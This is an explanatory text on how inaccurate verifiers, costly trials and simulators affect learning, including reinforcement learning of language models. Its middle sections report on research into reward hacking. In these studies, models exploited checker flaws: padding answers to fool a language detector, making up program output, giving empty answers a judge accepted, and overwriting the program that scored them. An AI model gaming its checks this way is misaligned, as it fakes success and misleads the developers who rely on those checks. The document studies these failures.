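J is the acceptance rate for right attempts minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that flips a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong attempts at a higher rate than right ones.

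If the errors are random, a policy with a true success rate of s will have a measured success rate of

FPR + J × s

Suppose a verifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, so J is 0.7. Policies that truly succeed 60% and 50% of the time will score 52% and 45%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and by the earlier sample-size formula, the number of trials needed to detect it rises from about 390 per policy to about 800. In general, the number of trials grows by a factor of about 1/J², which here is 2.04.

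This rule works when success rates are near 50%, but J can be a poor guide when success is rare. A developer with a perfect verifier needs about 2,300 trials of each policy to tell one that succeeds 2% of the time from one that succeeds 1% of the time. With a false negative rate of 20% and no false positives, J is 0.8 and the developer needs about 2,900 trials of each. With a false positive rate of 10% and no false negatives, J is higher, at 0.9, but the developer needs about 19,500. At a success rate of 1%, this last verifier accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one.

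### How random errors slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how GRPO learns from a verifier that makes random errors. In the simplest version, the policy's answers to a question are either right or wrong, and p is the share that are wrong. Training changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. Right answers score J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives the factor J/σ.

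J is the only factor that can be negative, so it determines the direction of learning. The share of wrong answers falls towards zero if J is positive, stays where it is apart from random drift if J is zero, and rises towards one if J is negative. The last factor is largest when half the answers are right, and zero when the policy never gives a right answer, because there is then nothing to reinforce.

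With a J of 0.7 and a success rate of 50%, the updates shrink to about 70% of their usual size. They shrink more on hard questions because false positives also increase σ. At a success rate of 1%, the same verifier raises σ from about 0.10 to 0.31 and shrinks the updates to about 23% of their usual size.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. The delay can be much longer near the end of training. Cutting the remaining wrong answers to a tenth takes about three times as many updates when there are no false negatives, but about ten times as many when there are, because once nearly all answers are right, most rejections are mistakes.

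To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its scores. Accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0. But in practice, training ends before a model that learns slowly has caught up. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in their review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, that with a J of 0.3, the language model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

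More training may not close that gap. Gupta and Joshi note that in Rad and colleagues' own analysis, training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model settles at a level that depends on J.

### Errors that a learner can trigger

The model assumes that the verifier's errors don't depend on what the policy writes. If a verifier wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

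In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by adding errors to a perfect checker. They trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with 256 answers per update and up to 500 updates. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right answer. Before training, the smaller model was right 20.6% of the time and the larger one 16.2%.

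| Error in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% |
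| Accepts any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, they switched to another format and kept improving. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

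False positives for nearly right answers made the models stop improving early. By about the fiftieth update, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so all the answers in a group usually had the same score and GRPO provided almost no training signal. The models didn't get worse, because learning to get close to the right answer doesn't prevent getting it right.

The programming term did more damage because, along with using the term, the models began writing code, which they couldn't run, and making up its output. The checker rewarded this as highly as a correct calculation, and the models stopped calculating correctly.

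Whether a flaw of this kind ruins training depends partly on how often the policy already triggers it and whether those answers are better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues tested this with different three-word phrases as triggers. Two phrases had a similar, slightly negative association with right answers. One appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and the trained model got 2% of its answers right. The other appeared in 5.9%, and the trained model got 89% right because it stopped using the phrase before it could benefit.

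J measured before training would not have predicted this collapse. With a trigger in about 13% of answers and no other errors, J starts at about 0.87, which in Rad and colleagues' model means only a modest delay. As the policy learns to use the trigger, the false positive rate approaches 100% and J approaches 0. A lower error rate before training can even lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. The initial error rate fell, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

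Running more trials can make this problem worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trigger. An update based on 256 answers has a 23% chance of including at least one of these, and an update based on 2,560 has a 92% chance. Averaging over the larger batch reduces random errors, but it also gives the policy more chances to produce an answer that triggers the flaw. Once every answer contains the trigger, further trials only confirm that the verifier rewards it.

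The same kinds of outcome appeared across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But Egashira and colleagues used one arithmetic task and errors they had designed themselves. The flaws also had to be reliable, since the models didn't learn to exploit the programming term when it worked only half the time.

Policies have exploited flaws in ordinary verifiers too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another case they cite, the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. It eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

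### Why experiments on wrong rewards seem to disagree

Some researchers report that language models learn well from very inaccurate rewards, while others find that inaccurate rewards do serious harm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With rewards reversed for half the questions (J = 0), training failed, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts.

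However, Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model in the same study collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed. J was 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly. The two models' abilities before this training may explain the difference, since Llama did worse than Qwen even with accurate rewards.

In another test, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. It still reached 70.2% on MATH-500, although its answers later became too long to finish and its score fell. Most of the improvement from 5% to 72% therefore required no information about which answers were right, so the small loss from reversed rewards is weak evidence that the model can learn new mathematics from such rewards.

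Even random rewards can appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Qwen model specialised in mathematics by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The question affects much of this literature because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

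Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys instead of reversed rewards. Earlier researchers had trained a model on its own wrong answers and found only a small drop in performance. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. They removed the right answers they could find, 16.4% of the data, and trained the model on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

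Having half the answers wrong lowered the MATH-500 score by about three points. Lv and colleagues found a similar loss of nearly four points when 40% of questions were reversed. The results are therefore much closer than the papers' conclusions, although the starting models differed.

A wrong answer key also does less damage per question than a reversed reward, because it accepts only the wrong answer that matches it, while a reversed reward accepts every wrong answer. J is 0 if half the questions have reversed rewards, but only slightly below 0.5 if half have wrong keys. But these keys came from the model's own mistakes, so they rewarded answers that it already tended to give. When all the keys were wrong, the model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys.

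Zhu and Kang found similar losses in accuracy from human mistakes in training data. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

The effect of random errors also depends on how they are spread. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye in which reversing every score in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual scores lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7 points. A likely reason is that if all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every score has no effect because the scores are still equal. Reversing only one makes a wrong answer look like a rare success, which GRPO reinforces strongly.

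### How often real verifiers are wrong

The table uses error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer.

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
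| Weak judge with science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |
| Reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers, often because they don't recognise the format. A checker may reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

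Test suites more often accept wrong programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Rajan used an automated attacker to look for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and for 18.4% on its first attempt, as cited by Gupta and Joshi. These figures measure how many tasks can be exploited, not how often an ordinary model would exploit them.

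A policy may never learn to exploit weak tests. In an experiment with simple Python problems, flawed tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 updates.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but the statement may not express what the mathematician meant. For example, a statement about every even prime greater than two is true whatever it claims, because no such number exists. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 possible faults, including empty statements like this and unprovable ones.

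Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, and using several of them may not help. In a study by Kohli, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdict was worth about two independent votes. A judge's error rate also depends on whose answers it checks. In one comparison, a judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If something similar happens during training, the judge will become less accurate as the policy improves.

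### Improving the check

If a verifier's errors are random and a developer knows how common they are, the developer can correct each score:

corrected score = (score − FPR) ÷ J

The corrected scores equal the true ones on average. With 40% false positives and 40% false negatives, a score of 1 becomes 3 and a score of 0 becomes −2. The correction also multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J² (25 here), where J is 1 minus the two error rates, so the learner still needs many more trials. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after that division. A related correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even though they used the true error rates.

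A small language model can reduce false negatives by reviewing only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each update 6% slower. The second check can introduce false positives, and the method's developers did not report how many.

Flaws that a policy can exploit are harder to remove. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on the tricks that had fooled it. This reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. However, a new search found other tricks that worked between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Better tests can help with code, but they need checking too. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests that a language model wrote rejected the correct solution.

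Another option is to use an accurate but expensive check some of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the perfect checker for one update in ten was enough to get training past most plateaus. Preventing the collapse required using it for one update in two. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers. The flawed checker then gave every answer the same score, so only the perfect checker affected learning. Even at one update in ten, a run of 500 updates would require 12,800 accurate checks.

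## What each trial takes from the budget

An accurate check can be expensive. If an expert charged $100 an hour and took half an hour per answer, the 12,800 accurate checks in the last example would cost $640,000. One expert would need 128 hours to check the 256 answers in a single update. With 256 experts, the wait would fall to half an hour for the same total fee, but hiring more would not shorten it.

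When all the trials in a round run at the same time, more money only adds trials to the round. Suppose a company has a year, $1 million and a test that takes a month. If each test costs $1,000, the company can run 12 rounds of about 83 tests. Doubling the budget raises that to about 167 tests per round, still in 12 rounds. If each test costs $200,000, the company can afford only five tests, so it can run at most five rounds, even though the year has room for 12.

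How long a trial takes doesn't determine how much it costs. A rocket's test flight may last ten minutes and use up a vehicle worth tens of millions of dollars. ALLHAT, a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, ran for seven years but was fairly cheap per patient. It cost $120 million for 42,000 patients, or about $2,900 each, according to *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure*. A conventional trial of more than 14,000 diabetic patients cost nearly $250 million, about six times as much per patient, with 23% of the total spent on monitoring.

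### Generating, running and judging an attempt

For a language model, the main cost is often generating the attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open mathematics problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 of computing or 72 hours, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none.

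These prices leave out the failures. The cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ pass rate

Astra's run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Another 172 attempts were on problems it never solved.

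Training on such attempts would be far more expensive. The AppWorld experiment described earlier used about 259,000 episodes, which at $300 each would cost $78 million. But the price should fall. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because smaller models come to match larger ones. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate large ones score especially well on them.

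Lean checks proofs automatically, but some of the effort this saves goes into writing them, since a proof that Lean can check may take far more work to write than one for mathematicians. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a result that the shorter proof could cite.

Automatic checks also cost money to build. Epoch AI says the main cost of its separate collection of open problems is paying mathematicians, because the problems and the programs that check solutions take so much labour. A checker that cost $10,000 to write would add $100 to the cost of each trial over 100 trials, but only ten cents over 100,000.

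In drug trials, running the attempt can be the largest cost. *Financial impact of participating in oncology clinical trials in a tertiary hospital* reports that phase 3 cancer trials at one Spanish hospital cost about €71,000 per patient. Medicines made up 92% of the total cost across all the hospital's trials. For an entire phase 3 trial, *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* quotes median estimates from $19 million to $200 million, excluding the cost of capital and of failed drugs.

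For a developer comparing ways to train a model, each trial is a whole training run. DeepSeek estimated that the final run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, assuming that processors rent for $2 an hour. This figure excludes earlier experiments. In physics, most of the money goes on the apparatus. The Large Hadron Collider's accelerator cost more than four billion Swiss francs, but physicists have used it for many experiments, so the cost of each depends on how they divide that sum.

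| Trial | Approximate cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt at an Erdős problem | Up to $300 | Up to 72 hours |
| Patient in ALLHAT | $2,900 | Up to seven years |
| Phase 3 cancer patient, Spanish hospital | €71,000 | Months to years |
| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | $5.6 million | About two months |
| Large Hadron Collider, accelerator only | Over 4 billion francs | Years |

### When a failed trial does harm

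The damage from a failed trial can cost far more than running the trial. If a trial costs $1 to run and has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage, its average cost is about $1,001. The damage often falls on people who had no part in the decision.

In the heart-drug trial described earlier, about 37 more patients died on encainide and flecainide than would have died at the placebo group's death rate. To limit how many people a bad treatment can hurt, researchers first give a new drug to a small number of people, review deaths during a trial, and can stop it early, but these precautions add rounds.

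Many learning algorithms explore by sometimes acting at random. A car that made ten decisions a second and chose 1% of them at random would do something random every ten seconds on average. Developers can't allow this on public roads, so they restrict the car to actions they already consider fairly safe, which gives them little evidence about the rare situations that matter most. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers.

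A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could lend to some of them as an experiment, but if it lent $5,000 each to 1,000 people and 30% repaid nothing, it would lose $1.5 million. A firm can absorb many small losses of this kind, but one large loss can put it out of business. The trading firm Knight Capital got fast, accurate feedback when it put faulty software into use in 2012, but it lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and nearly went bankrupt.

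A simulator removes most of this harm, to the extent that it resembles the real world.

### Choosing the next trial

When trials are expensive, it pays to think about which one to run next. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for this.

1. Run a few varied trials.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested option and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Calculate how much each option is expected to improve on the best result so far.
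4. Run the option with the highest expected improvement, add its result to the data and repeat from step 2.

If the prediction for an option is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the best result so far is b, the expected improvement is

EI = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. An option that turns out worse than b counts as zero improvement, because the learner can keep what it has.

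Suppose the best recipe so far yields 10 grams. The model predicts 10.5 grams for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 9 grams for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 4. The expected improvement is 0.54 grams for A and 1.15 for B, so B is the better test even though it will probably yield less than the current best. If B cost three times as much to test, A would offer more expected improvement per dollar.

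Another rule picks the trial with the most expected information per dollar. By the entropy formula given earlier, a $10 test that is equally likely to pass or fail provides one bit, or 0.1 bits per dollar. A $1 test that passes 95% of the time provides 0.29 bits, nearly three times as much per dollar. But the information has to bear on the decision, so a test that only shows which of two poor recipes is worse isn't worth paying for.

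Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of trials by choosing each one after seeing the result of the last, which takes more rounds. If each result takes a month, testing 100 recipes one at a time takes more than eight years. Testing a varied batch in each round is faster, but the learner then has to choose each recipe without knowing how the others in the batch did.

### Screening with a cheap test

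Multi-fidelity methods combine cheap, rough tests with expensive, accurate ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate molecules, of which 20 work. An accurate test costs $10,000 per molecule. A rough screen costs $100 and passes 80% of the molecules that work and 10% of those that don't.

| | Test everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Screening cost | $0 | $100,000 |
| Molecules given the accurate test | 1,000 | 114 |
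| Cost of accurate tests | $10 million | $1.14 million |
| Working molecules found | 20 | 16 |
| Cost per working molecule | $500,000 | $77,500 |

The screen loses four good molecules, but finding each of the others costs less than a sixth as much. If the company can easily get more candidates, the screen lowers the cost per success whenever

cost of screen ÷ cost of accurate test < (1 − π) × J

where π is the share of candidates that work and J is Youden's index from the previous section. Here J is 0.7 and π is 0.02, so the screen would be worth using at any price below $6,860. Even a mediocre screen can be valuable if it is cheap. But if the company needs the single best molecule, and that is one of the four the screen rejects, the saving may not be worth it.

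Measuring what a screen misses can be expensive too. Only four of the 886 rejected molecules work, so running the accurate test on 50 of them would cost $500,000 and would probably find none of the four. Screening 50 molecules already known to work would cost $5,000 and give a fair estimate of the screen's false negative rate, as long as those molecules resemble the new ones.

Successive halving, which Zohar Karnin, Tomer Koren and Oren Somekh introduced in 2013, tests candidates in several stages. A developer with 64 training recipes might run each for one hour, keep the better half, run those for two hours, and continue halving the number and doubling the time until the last recipe gets a 64-hour run. Each of the seven stages takes 64 hours of computing, for a total of 448 hours. Running all 64 recipes for 64 hours each would take 4,096 hours.

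The method fails when a poor recipe starts well. In the experiment on stale answers described earlier, the run with the longer lag was ahead before it collapsed, so a developer who compared the two runs at that point would have kept the wrong one.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can reduce the labour in each experiment and make it practical to run thousands at once. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds in six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, the language model GPT-5 designed recipes, and Ginkgo's robots mixed them and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next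 batch. People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

The six rounds tested 29,527 recipes, each normally in four 20-microlitre reactions on plastic plates. The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre. At that price, the ingredients for one reaction cost about three cents, not counting plates and equipment. Reactions usually took 20 hours, so the lab could have run about 200 in a row in six months. Instead, it ran six rounds, most with thousands of recipes.

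The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues achieved in 2025. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. GPT-5's choice of recipes accounts for only part of the improvement. The new mixture costs about $1,280 per litre, roughly $390 less than the old one, and about five sixths of that saving comes from using less cell extract and DNA. The lab's standard procedure fixed both amounts, so GPT-5 did not choose them, although a good recipe may have been necessary to get a high yield with less extract and DNA.

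Ginkgo's staff also improved the process between rounds. After the first round, when identical reactions often varied by more than 40%, they changed some of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. By the sample-size formula, this cuts the number of repeats needed to compare two recipes by a factor of about five. Before the fourth round, staff changed the DNA design and how they prepared the extract. GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Results improved sharply in that round, but there is no way to tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

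The plates were an imperfect screen. Reactions in small tubes get more oxygen and produce more protein, so staff retested promising recipes in tubes by hand. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest in tubes yielded 3.04 grams per litre there but had the lowest plate yield, 0.29. The one with the highest plate yield, 0.78, produced 2.77 grams per litre in tubes and cost $466 per gram of protein. After the fourth round, staff retested a varied set of good recipes instead of the top few, which gave recipes like the eventual winner a better chance of being retested.

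OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that the work needed human oversight. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their recipes on twelve other proteins, six had yields high enough for a standard laboratory test to detect.

In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reduced the cost of data from an automated lab that makes quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, in liquid flowing through a narrow channel. Earlier systems of this kind waited for each mixture to settle before measuring it. The new one varies the mixture continuously and measures it as it flows. The group reported that this produced at least ten times as much data. Because neighbouring measurements come from similar mixtures, the gain in information may be less than tenfold.

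### Using a trial more than once

A learner can also save money through experience replay, which means learning from the same trial several times. The learner stores past attempts in a buffer and mixes some of them into later updates. This has long been common in other kinds of reinforcement learning, but language-model developers usually discard each answer after one update because the policy has then changed, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

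Generating new answers can take around 80% of training time, according to an estimate cited by Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) in *ReFlow*. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (ICML 2026) argues that always using fresh answers is wasteful when generation takes up so much of the budget. It finds that a well-designed buffer of earlier answers can greatly reduce the computing needed without making the final model worse.

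A summary of that paper, jianyuh (2026), in *RL Experience Replay*, puts the saving at up to 40% and explains where it comes from. Suppose six processors write answers and two train the model, with neither group waiting for the other. Switching one processor from writing to training produces fewer answers and more updates. Each update then costs a third less computing, and the trainers use each answer about 1.8 times on average. The paper's formula for the best amount of reuse is

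y = √(μ ÷ (ρ + 1/x))

where y is the average number of times the trainers use an answer and μ is the cost of generating an answer relative to training on it. The buffer holds x updates' worth of new answers, and ρ measures how strongly the stored answers are correlated. If x and ρ stay the same, making generation four times as expensive doubles the best amount of reuse.

However, careless reuse can cancel the saving. Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's answers slowed learning and lowered the final score. Their system adjusts the mix of fresh and old answers during training and moves processors between writing answers and training as needed. It processed up to 2.06 times as many training samples per hour as other systems, with similar or better results.

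In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) used replay to get more from the same number of new answers instead of generating fewer. They kept every new answer that carried a learning signal and added half as many old ones, none more than ten updates old. They favoured answers with large advantages, such as the only correct answer in a group. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation between training runs.

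| Method | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without replay | 11.2 ± 0.2 | 15.9 ± 0.1 | 27.8 ± 1.0 |
| Simple replay, chosen at random | 11.3 ± 0.2 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 26.9 ± 1.7 |
| Yoo and colleagues' method | 11.8 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.2 | 29.4 ± 2.3 |

Simple replay made no clear difference. The new method scored highest at every model size, but its gain on the largest model was smaller than the variation between its runs.

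*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that generating answers is still cheaper than interacting with the physical world. A developer who finds that old answers are harming a model can pay for new ones. Researchers working with robots or patients often can't, so reusing old data is worth more to them, even when the data fit the current policy poorly. But reusing ten patients' records a hundred times still provides results from only ten patients, and a learner that treats the records as coming from a thousand patients will be far too confident.

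## Simulators and the gap between simulation and reality

A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen after each action. Unlike a store of old records, it can produce any number of new trials. It shortens latency because a computer can simulate an hour of driving in far less than an hour. It is also safer, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. A learner can return to an earlier situation and try a different action, which helps with credit assignment.

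In exchange, the feedback becomes less verifiable, because the learner's results contain a systematic error wherever the program differs from the world. Chess avoids this problem because a program that applies its rules reproduces the real game exactly, but a program that calculates how a rubber foot grips a wet floor only approximates the grip. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator is used in the real world.

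The amount of time simulation saves also varies. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), collecting 50 successful demonstrations of a humanoid robot task was only 1.4 to 2.4 times faster in simulation than with people steering a real robot. Between 66% and 75% of the simulated attempts failed.

### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits how wrong a simulator's prediction of a policy's total reward can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for episodes of H steps in which each step earns between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next situation at any step. If the simulator calculates the rewards themselves correctly, then

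prediction error ≤ ε × H(H − 1)/2

The reasoning takes three steps.

1. After one step, the simulated and real situations differ with a probability of at most ε.
2. After t steps, they differ with a probability of at most tε.
3. When they differ, the predicted reward for that step can be wrong by up to 1. Adding up tε for every step of the episode gives the bound.

With H = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the prediction can be wrong by about 50 points out of a possible 1,000. For example, a walking robot might earn 1 point for each step it is upright. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it has a one in 10,000 chance of falling at each step and can't get up. The simulator predicts 1,000 points, while the real robot averages about 952. If the robot could get up within ten steps, it would lose only about 1 point on average.

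The robot loses 48 points rather than 50 because it can fall only once, which the simple bound ignores. Lobel and Parr derive a tighter bound that accounts for this, and use two worlds like these to prove that no smaller bound would always hold. The difference between the two bounds matters most when the simulator is poor.

| Error per step, ε | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 48 |
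| 0.001 | 500 | 368 |
| 0.01 | 4,995 | 900 |

A learner that trains in the simulator can lose twice as much. The simulator might overrate one policy by 50 points and underrate the best policy by 50, so the learner could end up with a policy almost 100 points worse than the best. The possible loss is about εH², so doubling the task length H roughly quadruples it.

Simulation errors matter less in tasks with a single reward at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if this reward lies between 0 and 1, errors in the simulated steps can change its predicted average by at most Hε. In the example, that is 0.1, or ten percentage points in the success rate. The alternative in the paper's title is to train a model to predict the final reward directly. This model's errors don't build up over simulated steps, but it still has to predict the reward accurately.

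All these figures are worst cases, since many errors cancel out or don't affect the reward. But better mathematics can't remove the dependence on the length of the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements therefore have to come from how developers train the simulator.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

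Suppose 1,000 ways of walking are equally good in reality, but the simulator's errors shift their scores by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points. The walk with the highest simulated score will look about 16 points better than it is. If this excess came from noise, it would disappear in fresh trials, but running the simulation again gives the same wrong score.

A learner can also make a simulator's error larger by changing its behaviour. If the simulator's contact formula gives a foot slightly more energy when it leaves the ground than it had on landing, an ordinary walk hardly benefits, but a learner rewarded for speed will get more reward by bouncing, and still more by bouncing harder. An error that removed energy would do less damage because the learner could avoid the movements that trigger it, just as it can avoid correct answers that a verifier wrongly rejects.

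Training moves the policy towards situations the simulator's developers never measured. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma for simulators learned from data. Its bound has an extra term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. For instance, a simulator fitted to recordings of careful drivers has little data on skids.

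### Four ways to narrow the gap

In system identification, developers measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match. Suppose a robot pushes a block at one metre per second and lets go, and the block slides 25 centimetres. A simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.30 predicts 17 centimetres. Lowering the coefficient to 0.20 corrects the prediction. This approach assumes that the simulator has the right equations and only the numbers in them are wrong. If the table has a sticky patch, no single coefficient will fit every push.

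Domain randomization accepts that some of the numbers will remain uncertain.

1. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, weight or lighting.
2. Draw new values from these ranges at the start of every episode.
3. Train one policy to earn the highest average reward across all the simulated worlds.

A policy trained to work in many simulated worlds can't rely on a flaw found in only one of them, although it can still exploit one they all share. This method assumes that the real world resembles at least some of the simulated ones, and it works much better if the policy has memory. Suppose a robot holds a cup that is equally likely to be heavy or light, and gets 1 point for every step on which it uses the right grip. Without memory, it has to guess at each step and averages 500 points over 1,000 steps. With memory, it guesses once, sees whether the cup slips, and gets at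 least 999.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove when this works. They assume that the real world is one of M simulated worlds and that training finds the policy with the best average reward. They measure the gap as the reward this policy loses compared with the best policy for the real world. For an episode of H steps, the gap is at most on the order of

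D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the loss grows with the square root of the episode's length, so in an episode 100 times as long, the loss per step is about a tenth as large. If the simulated worlds are easy to tell apart, the total loss grows even more slowly, as a power of log H.

The guarantee fails if mistakes are permanent. If the wrong grip breaks the cup, the robot can no longer use what it learns about which cup it had. If there are infinitely many simulated worlds, the guarantee also requires a reasonable share of them to behave much like the real one. Even when the guarantee holds, it may be weak. With ten worlds and D = 10, ignoring constant factors, an episode must last more than about 1.7 million steps before the bound is smaller than the most a policy could lose.

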